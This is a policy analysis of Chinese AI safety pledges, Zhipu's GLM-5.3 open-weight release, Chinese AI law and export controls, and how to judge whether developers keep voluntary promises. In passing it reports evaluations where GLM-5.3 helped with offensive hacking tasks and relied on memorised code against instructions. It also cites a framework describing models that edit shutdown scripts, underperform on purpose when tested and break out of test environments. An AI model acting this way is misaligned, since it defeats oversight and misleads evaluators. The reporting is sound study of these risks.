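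That similarity is uncomfortable for Zhipu. In the spring, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and the defenders who received it used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. About four months later, anyone could download a model of roughly the same ability.

Anthropic competes directly with Zhipu and makes money from closed models, which is a reason to be wary of its comparison between GLM-5.3's safeguards and its own. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's complaints about Chinese open models used to be mainly about intellectual property and are now mostly about safety. But Anthropic is not the only source for the finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

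Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported similar results in October. It tested GLM-5.3's officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several connected steps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

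Irregular also found reason to doubt some of the benchmark scores. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model used memorized code in about 80 percent of the successful runs that researchers examined. In a separate test, it kept reproducing memorized code even after Irregular explicitly told it not to. Zhipu's high score on CyberGym, which uses known flaws, may therefore partly reflect memorization, although the same could be true of its American rivals' scores.

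Japan's AI Safety Institute supported Zhipu's public claim that GLM-5.3's hacking skills had jumped, which was the claim that mattered most to the delay. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

### Did Zhipu do what it promised in Seoul?

The main Seoul promises can be set against what Zhipu did with each model:

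| Seoul promise | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before release | No published results on hacking or misuse | Published hacking scores and used outside testers |
| State a risk threshold in advance | No | No |
| Tie the decision to release to the threshold | No | No, but delayed the weights for safety work |
| Keep safeguards working after release | Weak in outside tests | Weak in outside tests |

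Zhipu assessed GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2. It measured hacking skill in three ways, explained the methods in detail and brought in outsiders before releasing the weights. But the model card gives no results for the safeguards, and none of its benchmarks tests whether GLM-5.3 would help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI and SaferAI had both found GLM-5.2 weak on sensitive biology, so this was a known problem that Zhipu could have addressed publicly.

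Zhipu had never published a safety framework or a threshold for hacking skills. When it said that these skills had grown faster than expected, it did not say what level it had expected or what level would have been too high. A score of 54 percent on ExploitBench led to a two-week delay, but nobody outside the company can tell whether 70 percent would have led to a longer delay or to no release at all.

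Zhipu announced an approximate release date before its partners had finished their evaluations, and it kept to that date. A company can reasonably estimate how long its tests will take, and Zhipu might have postponed again if they had gone badly. But clause IV asks a developer to go ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold. Zhipu had no threshold and published no such judgement. Cornelißen concluded that outsiders could not tell what the two weeks had achieved.

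Most of the safeguards that Zhipu described do not apply to the downloadable model. The systems that screen requests and monitor the model run on the company's servers, so the download includes only the refusals trained into the model. Irregular's results suggest that these refusals did little to stop offensive tasks, and CAISI warned in July that users can remove such refusals from an open model. The release also weakened the trusted access programme. Zhipu could ask for identification before letting a customer use sensitive functions on its own service, but after 28 August someone who failed that check could download the model instead.

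Zhipu could argue that GLM-5.3, which CAISI put four months behind, was not a frontier model and so fell outside the Seoul commitments. That defence would be awkward because Zhipu had just advertised a higher CyberGym score than any American model's.

### Was the delay a real cost?

On a favourable reading, Zhipu gave up something valuable for safety. It announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, so two weeks is almost a quarter of the time that a Zhipu model might remain the company's newest. Zhipu also wins users abroad by offering free weights, and Moonshot and Alibaba had strong open models of their own. Zhipu said publicly that its product was dangerous, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. That will make it harder for the company to release a more capable model without explanation.

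The delay probably cost Zhipu less than this suggests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu was already selling access through subscriptions and its own servers before it published the weights. Customers who wanted the model in those two weeks had to pay Zhipu for it, so the delay may have increased revenue. Short gaps between a launch and the release of weights were also not unusual. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, according to CAISI. Zhipu waited about three days longer than Moonshot planned to, and Moonshot had not claimed to be delaying for safety.

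Zhipu had other reasons to talk about safety. Its market value had grown from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July, by CAISI's figures, and it was planning a second stock listing, in Shanghai. A warning that its model was almost as good at hacking as Mythos also advertised the model. Axios noted that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models, which gave the company a reason to look responsible. Zhipu's concern may still have been sincere, since companies often do the right thing when it also benefits them.

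On the less favourable reading, the delay hardly matters because the release was permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Zhipu imposed a comparable restriction for two weeks, then made it impossible to enforce by releasing the weights. A delay can protect people if defenders use the time to fix flaws, but two weeks is very short when the partners had found more than 2,000 of them. The comparison with the American companies is slightly unfair, because they make money partly by keeping their weights secret, while Zhipu would have had to give up its usual way of doing business. Continued restraint would therefore cost Zhipu more, but this doesn't make the model any less dangerous.

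Judged against the Seoul promise, the less favourable reading is stronger, because the outside tests suggest that the safeguards were not adequate on 28 August. The favourable reading is still right that Zhipu noticed a dangerous ability, said so publicly and changed its release plan, and that it handled GLM-5.3 clearly better than it had handled GLM-5.2 ten weeks earlier.

By 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's release, no serious attack had been publicly attributed to it, wrote Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had called the model a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of hacking skills. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence in Tang's favour, but the period is short, and investigators will often be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer. Zhipu also could not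 have known in August how the release would turn out.

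## Does the Chinese state make the promises binding?

Neither pledge is legally binding in China. But a state institute organised the AIIA commitments, and the government has legal powers over AI that it could use to enforce such promises. So far it has used those powers mainly to control the output of public chatbots and, since October 2026, to track which AI technology leaves the country.

### From the ministry to the alliance

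The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees China's technology industries, guides a consortium called the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, leads the consortium's work. Singer thought this backing gave the AIIA commitments particular weight, because industry initiatives in China usually follow the government's priorities.

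A company that ignores the pledge therefore risks annoying the ministry responsible for its industry. It might lose influence over technical standards or get less help from officials. These consequences are plausible, but there is no public example of a signer facing one. Four of the 22 signers disclosed no practices in July 2025, and CAICT continued to count them as signers.

The ministry also does not decide whether a chatbot can launch. The Cyberspace Administration does, and it did not organise the pledge, so a company could disappoint CAICT and still get its product approved.

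### Did an earlier pledge become law?

Singer's main evidence that such pledges matter is a precedent. He wrote that in 2019 and 2020, alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge, and that this work became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the AIIA commitments follow the same course, they could become compulsory in a few years.

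The dates are compatible with this. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, one to just over three years after the alliance's work, depending on when in 2019 or 2020 one starts counting. The deepfake rules took effect on 10 January 2023, two to four years after that work. On that timetable, a pledge from December 2024 would become law between early 2026 and the end of 2028, so it is too early to say the precedent has failed.

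It is much less clear which parts of the pledge carried over into the rules. The rules require companies to register their algorithms, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and label deepfakes. Singer does not name any clause of the pledge that already contained these specific duties. Shared general language about fairness or transparency would be weak evidence that the pledge influenced the rules, because almost every set of AI principles from those years contained it. The government was also cracking down on technology companies at the time, and it might have written the same rules without the alliance.

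The alliance could have influenced the law through the industry ministry, which was one of the agencies that issued both sets of rules. Tang Ning, of a Chinese cybersecurity industry alliance, said in September 2026 that industry bodies could bring companies together to write group standards, and even industry and national ones, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report. The alliance probably influenced the earlier rules, but Singer's evidence does not show that it laid their foundation.

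Even a reliable precedent would not produce the restraint that matters to the competition argument, because a law that copied the AIIA commitments would still have no risk thresholds and no duty to stop.

### What does the law test for?

Unlike the pledges, China's Interim Measures for generative AI are law, in force since 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. A company that skips registration can lose its service. The measures exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally.

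The standard behind the assessment comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongs such as the theft of trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy is critical. The February 2024 version requires developers to sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Developers must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, mostly about politics and discrimination, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them.

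None of the five groups covers models that help with biological or chemical weapons, are skilled at hacking, or deceive their testers. Ng noted that the first draft of the national standard, from May 2024, did not specify long-term risks.

In Remler's figures, MiniMax's refusal rate on harmful biological questions fell to under 1 percent, far below the 95 percent in the rule. The two tests use different questions, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but Chinese developers can evidently train models to refuse when a regulator checks. MiniMax had promised to deal with severe risks when it joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, but the law did not require it to prove that its model would refuse harmful biological questions.

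Later legal changes have not filled this gap. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a 2025 revision of an existing law added provisions on AI but created no new binding obligations for developers and did not address specific dangers such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. That September, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. They establish channels that officials could use in a catastrophe, but do not explicitly cover the risks of frontier models.

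Some officials recognise that testing is inadequate. CNR quoted Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, as saying that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails and checks for poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components. He was criticising the compliance system as it stood in September 2026, three years after registration began.

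Open weights create a further problem because the 2023 measures regulate services, and a developer that publishes weights for people abroad to run is not obviously providing a service to the Chinese public. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is a fair reading of the government's inaction, but officials may also have allowed the releases without knowing how dangerous the models were. Zhipu, for example, had published no hacking tests of GLM-5.2 for them to consult.

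### How official documents treat catastrophic risk

Official concern about catastrophic risk has grown faster than the law. The clearest record of this concern is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024 and has revised every year since.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. In a single sentence, it warns that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Its technical measures against ethical risks are to filter training data for discrimination and to equip AI in important sectors with emergency controls, neither of which would do much about a system that was copying itself.

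The first version was more practical about weapons. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training and to trace how customers use their systems. It also proposed registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. Such a rule would match the frontier models covered in Seoul more closely than the 2023 measures, which select services by their influence on public opinion.

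In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the framework's second version. The third version, which Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates to 14 September 2026, takes these concerns further. The committee wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from research institutes and companies.

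TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a present problem, and preventing it is now one of the framework's five governing principles. The committee writes in the preface that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control. The framework also lists behaviour that departs from what developers intended as a risk of today's models. Its examples describe models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

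The change on open models is just as clear. The 2024 list of risks had no entry for them, and the closest it came was a warning that flaws in a foundation model can spread to products built on it. By 2026 the committee was warning that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. This matches what happened with GLM-5.3 a few weeks earlier. The committee also criticised closed models because outsiders have difficulty auditing their safety rules, so it was not arguing that developers should keep their weights secret.

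Neither version is legally binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, and TC260 describes the third as an attempt to build consensus on good practice. Both versions are still a guide to future standards, because TC260 also wrote the standard that the registration system uses.

Other official and semi-official bodies have moved in the same direction. CAICT released a second version of its safety benchmark in February 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* found that it gave significantly more attention to frontier risks. A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the Cyberspace Administration, proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, these would include suspending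 dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. That comes close to the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments, but it is a proposal for governments and does not bind Chinese developers.

The leadership's own view is less clear. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials had not made up their minds about it. The documents fit this account well. The government keeps adding to the list, so it probably has not dismissed catastrophic risk as unimportant, but it has made none of the tests compulsory, as it probably would have if it had decided the risk was urgent.

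### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China launched the association on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of eight existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua and Peking universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory (DigiChina, *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, 2025). Its website named ten experts but no director, and DigiChina found no clear sign that the association was a government office.

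Even so, the institute has strong connections. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found its leaders' claim of government support credible, although the exact relationship was unclear. Its prominent members can get the attention of senior officials. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

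The association has no means of checking what companies do. The American and British institutes test models for dangerous abilities, but Singer and his co-authors saw few signs that the Chinese association would take on this work. AI Frontiers found that it also lacked the staff and budget to do so. Some members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but they already did so before the association existed.

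Singer and colleagues suggested that an early test of the association's influence at home would be whether concrete commitments followed from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The revised pledge issued there on behalf of its members still had no thresholds, so the association had helped to extend the pledge without making it more demanding.

### Was Beijing about to restrict open models?

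The strongest apparent sign of state control over open models came in July 2026, when Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access. Officials had discussed the limits, which would also cover unreleased models, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the commerce ministry had led closed-door talks since June. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but officials had not decided anything.

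Xi Jinping sent a different signal in the same month. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that he told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about AI in that speech, but gave little sign that a ban was coming.

The proposed export controls were milder than the July reports suggested. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) and invited public comments until 15 November. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately. Anything already public through open-source release or academic papers was exempt, so GLM-5.3 could stay online.

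Two of the proposed controls concern the abilities that made GLM-5.3 controversial. A commerce ministry spokesperson said China would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps to find software flaws. But the spokesperson said companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, with approval more or less on declaration. Xinhua reported that selling access from Chinese servers would not count as exporting a model, but installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would.

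Registration seems to be quick. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The main details the ministry asks for, which do not include safety test results, are the parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and its expected price.

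The motive may have been safety rather than advantage. The ministry gave safety as its first reason, warning that criminals or hostile groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks. The exemption for online access also makes sense on safety grounds, since a company can monitor its own servers and cut off an attacker.

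There is at least as good a case that the export controls are meant to protect China's competitive advantage. The same announcement covers biotechnology and solar panel manufacturing, where China has an industrial lead to protect and loss of control is not a concern. The exemption for online access lets Chinese companies keep earning money abroad while the technology stays in China. A rule aimed mainly at the model's dangers would also restrict what companies release inside China, which export controls do not do.

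Automatic licences for open-source release fit neither motive well. Publishing weights is the one kind of export a developer can never undo, and it gives rivals the technology for free. The most likely explanation is that the government values the spread of Chinese open models and wanted to know what developers were exporting without stopping much of it. A speaker on the Trivium China Podcast described officials as balancing competitiveness, cybersecurity and controllability. Concordia AI summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight".

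Tighter rules may still come. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce a tiered system to balance the risks of open models against their benefits. If officials applied the prohibition on malicious-code technology to a general model with strong hacking skills, it would also create a compulsory threshold of the kind Zhipu never set for itself, though only for exports.

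### Firmer than an American promise, or easier to drop?

State backing could make a Chinese pledge firmer than an American one, even if the Chinese developer is no more sincere. Several American developers have weakened their safety frameworks because a rival might not show the same restraint. A Chinese regulator could remove that excuse by imposing the same test on every developer, including companies such as Moonshot that signed nothing. 18 of 22 signers answered CAICT's request for disclosures although the law didn't require them to, so the companies do respond to a state institute when the task is easy.

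The Party's power over companies could also make their promises less binding. If the Party can override a company, a pledge that depends on official support lasts only as long as that support does. A signer whose safety tests became inconvenient to the government could not easily appeal to a court or the press. Political pressure can also undermine American promises, but an American company that wants to keep its commitments has more room to resist.

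For catastrophic risks, the second inference currently has more support. Beijing has made developers test for political content but lets them decide whether to test for biological weapons risks, which reflects its priorities rather than a lack of power. It has also backed the weaker promise. The ministry's think tank organised the AIIA commitments, but China stayed out of the agreement between governments in Seoul to work toward shared thresholds. Zhipu's promise not to deploy a model that it cannot make safe therefore has no more state support than the same promise from OpenAI.

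That could change faster in China than in the United States, because the registration system already exists and every public chatbot would have to pass any test officials added to it. Such a test would be less effective for open-weight models, since users could still train them to stop refusing.

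## What evidence would show that a promise restrains a developer?

Signers face no penalty under Chinese law or the pledges themselves for breaking these promises. Outsiders therefore have to judge from a company's conduct whether its promise restrains it, and some kinds of conduct are much better evidence than others.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists and political scientists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses almost nothing by making it, whether or not the speaker means it. A costly signal is an act that a party would find hard to perform if it did not mean its promise. Heavy spending alone proves little, because a rich company can afford many empty gestures. The act has to burden an insincere party more than a sincere one. For instance, a developer that already tests its models carefully can easily publish an outside tester's report, but a careless developer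 would have to start testing or publish embarrassing results.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts such signals by when the sender pays and whether keeping the promise changes the cost. In the CSET brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the same four kinds to AI:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example in AI |
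|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | When making the promise | None | Building facilities to test models |
| Installment | Later, in any case | None | Verifying AI systems over a long period |
| Reducible | When making the promise | Offsets some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret |
| Tied hands | Later, only after breaking the promise | Avoids the cost | Promising publicly to test models |

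A signature on either pledge restrains a developer mainly through the penalty for breaking the promise later. Zhipu gave up almost nothing to sign in Seoul, so its signature is only as convincing as that penalty, which seems to have been small. Zhipu missed the deadline for its safety framework, and its market value still grew about ninefold between January and July 2026, so investors punished it little, if at all.

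*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises a similar doubt about governments, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival. Zhipu's Chinese customers have just as little reason to care about a promise the company made at a foreign summit.

Quek also tested the four kinds of cost in experiments. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a free one only when they were high. Reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believed, not whether senders kept their word, but they suggest that few people will find a signature alone persuasive.

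### How much should a signature count?

Signing a pledge can be weak evidence that a developer is restrained, meaning that it would hold back a dangerous model even if doing so put it at a real disadvantage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 of 100 developers are restrained, and that 90 percent of restrained developers and 70 percent of unrestrained ones would sign. Then 18 restrained and 56 unrestrained developers sign. A signer therefore has an 18 in 74 chance of being restrained, or about 24 percent, which is only slightly higher than the 20 percent for all developers.

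If 60 percent of restrained developers and 10 percent of unrestrained ones would publish a safety framework and let an outsider audit it, doing both is enough to raise from 20 to 60 percent the chance that a developer is restrained.

| What the developer does | Restrained developers | Unrestrained developers | Chance that it is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 18 | 56 | 24% |
| Does not sign | 2 | 24 | 8% |
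| Publishes an audited framework | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Does not publish one | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Signs but does not publish | 7.2 | 50.4 | 12.5% |

The last row assumes that, within each group, signing does not affect how likely a developer is to publish. A developer that signs and then publishes nothing ends up with a 12.5 percent chance, lower than where it started. Zhipu is in that position, but its real chance could be very different.

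The result depends heavily on how often a restrained Chinese developer would publish a framework. Chinese industry insiders say their companies manage risk in their own way. If they are right, 20 percent of restrained developers and 5 percent of unrestrained ones might publish a framework. Failing to publish would then lower the chance that a developer is restrained only from 20 to about 17 percent. The drop would be larger for Zhipu, which promised a framework, because a restrained company is more likely to publish one after promising to.

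### Which evidence best separates the two kinds of developer?

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from best to worst. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often restrained and unrestrained developers produce each kind.

| Evidence | An advocate should predict | A sceptic should predict | Who could observe it | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A release cancelled or delayed at real cost | Signers lose sales to keep a dangerous model back | Delays are short and cheap | Customers and rivals, if they know the model exists | Blame safety for a delay with another cause |
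| 2. Outside access before release | Independent testers get in and can publish | Only chosen partners get in | The testers | Supply a safer version or too little time |
| 3. Penalties for breach | Signers accept penalties that outsiders can trigger | Signers refuse them | Courts, regulators and business partners | Accept penalties only for breaches nobody can detect |
| 4. A framework with thresholds set in advance | Signers keep to specific limits | Limits are vague, or loosen as models approach them | Anyone | Set the limits out of reach |
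| 5. Test results published before release | Signers include bad results | Signers publish flattering scores | Anyone, though checking them takes access | Test weakly or omit failures |
| 6. Safety staff and spending | Both grow as models improve | Teams stay small and powerless | Mostly the company | Relabel ordinary staff |

A cancelled release is the strongest evidence, because an unrestrained developer would have the most to lose by cancelling. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* gives the American example of Anthropic, which withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 even though it was the company's most capable model at the time. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is much weaker evidence, since the company sold access to the model during those two weeks.

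Even an expensive decision can have a motive other than keeping a promise. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* notes that once expensive models are released, open models, mostly from China, copy and undercut them. A developer could therefore limit access to a model to protect its investment as well as the public. Governments also keep models off the market. After the US government restricted two of Anthropic's newer models in June 2026, the company suspended both for everyone, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An observer who knew only that the models had gone offline could have mistaken a state order for voluntary restraint. That mistake is at least as easy to make in China, where officials negotiate with developers in private.

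This evidence is also rare. A developer whose models have never reached a dangerous level has had no safety reason to cancel a release, so the absence of a cancelled release is weak evidence about whether its promise restrains it.

Outside access can provide evidence without a crisis. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models had received government approval before their wide release, which would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Zhipu's open weights give outsiders more access than either American company does, but only after release, when a bad result can no longer stop it. Access before release would be most convincing if the testers could publish their findings without Zhipu's permission. Americans might not trust a Chinese state institute to do the testing, and Beijing might not accept a foreign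 one.

Penalties can restrain even a developer that never meant its promise. Volunteering for them is some evidence of a company's intentions, while penalties imposed by a government are much weaker evidence but may do more to change behaviour. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Because careless companies under that law now have to publish too, an American framework is weaker evidence of sincerity than it was in 2024.

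Chinese regulators do punish companies for breaking the law. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reports that the first phase of a campaign by the Cyberspace Administration dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. The problems included missing registrations, weak filters and unlabelled AI-generated content, which breached legal duties rather than the AIIA commitments.

A framework takes little effort to write, but one with specific thresholds makes later evidence more useful, because anyone can check whether a score such as GLM-5.3's on ExploitBench crosses the limit. Results from testing a model's safeguards are better evidence than results from testing its abilities, because few companies would boast about a model that helps attackers.

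Staff numbers rank last as evidence because outsiders can rarely check them and a large team may have no authority. CAICT writes that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to a single business department, which has trouble coordinating the others. In a July 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, Zhipu called its safety staffing confidential. xAI reported one safety team of three people and another of one.

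Zhipu's other answers in that survey show the danger of relying on self-reports. It reported training its models to excel at dangerous tasks in several fields, including biology and hacking, to test how harmful they could become. OpenAI and xAI reported no such tests. Zhipu also said that it had a written policy of telling a regulator about any model that exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, which neither American company had. These answers make Zhipu look more careful than OpenAI. But Zhipu also said that it had published its safety framework, the one claim that outsiders could easily check, and this appears to have been false, since METR found no such framework.

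Even a developer's willingness to answer a survey is a poor guide to whether its promises restrain it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all left the same survey unanswered, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

### How did researchers score the White House commitments?

The closest model for a systematic check comes from the United States, where *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The commitments covered subjects such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and public reporting. Fifteen of the companies made them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

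The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had red-teamed its models internally. That produced 480 scores. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a zero if they didn't find enough evidence. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

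The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent, or four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies.

Many of the highest scores came from promises that were easy to keep. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because half of them made no such models and passed automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Two other indicators separated the companies much better. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every listed risk, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

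The average score was lowest for the security of model weights, but the figure is uncertain because the abstract gives 17 percent and the results section gives 22.9 percent. The two differ because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the data. The error doesn't affect the main findings, but it shows how much one company's score can change the average in such a small group.

A more serious limit is that a zero may mean a company did the work but didn't publish it. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the commitments did not require public evidence, although the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) did include a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures.

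The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything, because it has no comparison group of companies that never signed. The first seven signers averaged 69.0 percent and the next eight 44.6 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the higher average does not necessarily mean that signing made those companies more careful.

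Asking the companies directly can reveal unpublished work. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signers of the same commitments asking for statements of their progress. Researchers would still have to check the replies, as Zhipu's survey answers show.

### Could the same method work for the AIIA commitments?

Much of the American study's method would also work for the six AIIA commitments. They can be split into roughly 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has named a leader for AI safety or red-teams every update. Scoring all 22 signers would produce about 550 scores. If two researchers disagreed as often as in the American study, they would have about 134 disagreements to settle.

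Researchers would first have to choose which version of the commitments to test. The December 2024 version is safer because it is unclear whether the original signers accepted the additions of July 2025. Researchers would also need to read Chinese, both to find the evidence and to interpret the promises. The English promise about open-source projects is vague, but the Chinese wording of the 2025 version, which Secrss (2025) reprints, refers to measures taken when a company makes something open source. One usable indicator may therefore be whether the company published its safety measures by the day it released the weights.

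The alliance's website lists too few practices to complete the scorecard, so researchers would also have to search model documentation, service agreements and technical papers. A missing answer would count against a company more than it did in the American study, because the AIIA signers promised in general terms to disclose their safety measures. A company that red-teams a model but never discloses it has fallen short of that promise.

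The signers also do very different work. China Mobile runs a telephone network, while DeepSeek builds language models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role. A Chinese scorecard could at least mark a question "not applicable" when it doesn't fit a company's work, instead of automatically giving the company a pass.

The hardest part would be separating the pledge's effect from the law's. During the 2026 campaign, according to Merits & Tree, DeepSeek built checks for abnormal data into its collection process, and MiniMax identified and blocked attempts to write viruses. DeepSeek's checks would earn it a point for guarding against poisoned data, which the AIIA commitments require. But the campaign also targeted poisoned data, so DeepSeek may have added the checks because of the regulator rather than the pledge.

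Researchers could partly separate the pledge's effect from other causes by scoring each company before and after December 2024 and comparing signers with a developer that never signed, such as Moonshot. The pledge would be a plausible cause if signers improved and Moonshot did not, but regulation or pressure from customers would be a better explanation if both improved equally. The comparison would only be suggestive because so few companies are outside the pledge.

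Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI would also need to be scored separately on the Seoul commitments, since only those contain a promise to stop. The companies could make scoring easier by publishing, as Anthropic does, a page that lists each of their voluntary commitments alongside what they have done about it.

### Does Chinese restraint depend on American restraint?

The competition argument relies on a prediction about what Chinese developers would do if American developers held back. Their compliance record comes from a period when American developers were mostly pressing ahead, and they could act very differently if that changed.

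Suppose, again for illustration, that 10 percent of Chinese developers would restrain themselves whatever Americans did, 30 percent would do so only if Americans did, and 60 percent never would. While Americans race, researchers would find 10 percent of Chinese developers restrained. They would find the same share if the 30 percent would never restrain themselves either. But American restraint would raise the share to 40 percent in the first case and leave it at 10 percent in the second.

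American companies pose the same puzzle. When Anthropic weakened its main safety promise as competition grew, Heidy Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic was willing to pause only if its rivals also paused. Both explanations fit the change. A Chinese signer that has published nothing could likewise be insincere or waiting for others to go first.

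Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic withheld a model with similar hacking ability. This is the closest thing to a real test, and it supports the sceptics, but it is only one case. Anthropic had also built stronger models in the meantime and supplied them to approved organisations, which Zhipu could reasonably have seen as a way of selling AI rather than as restraint.

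Better evidence would come from a conditional promise made in advance. Zhipu could say that it will keep the weights of any model above a certain hacking score private for as long as named American developers limit access to theirs. Observers could then check whether each side was doing its part. An American developer could also take a limited first step, such as four weeks of outside testing before every release for a year, and see whether Chinese developers lengthened their own testing. If they did so soon afterward, that would be some evidence of conditional restraint, especially if they cited the American step as their reason.

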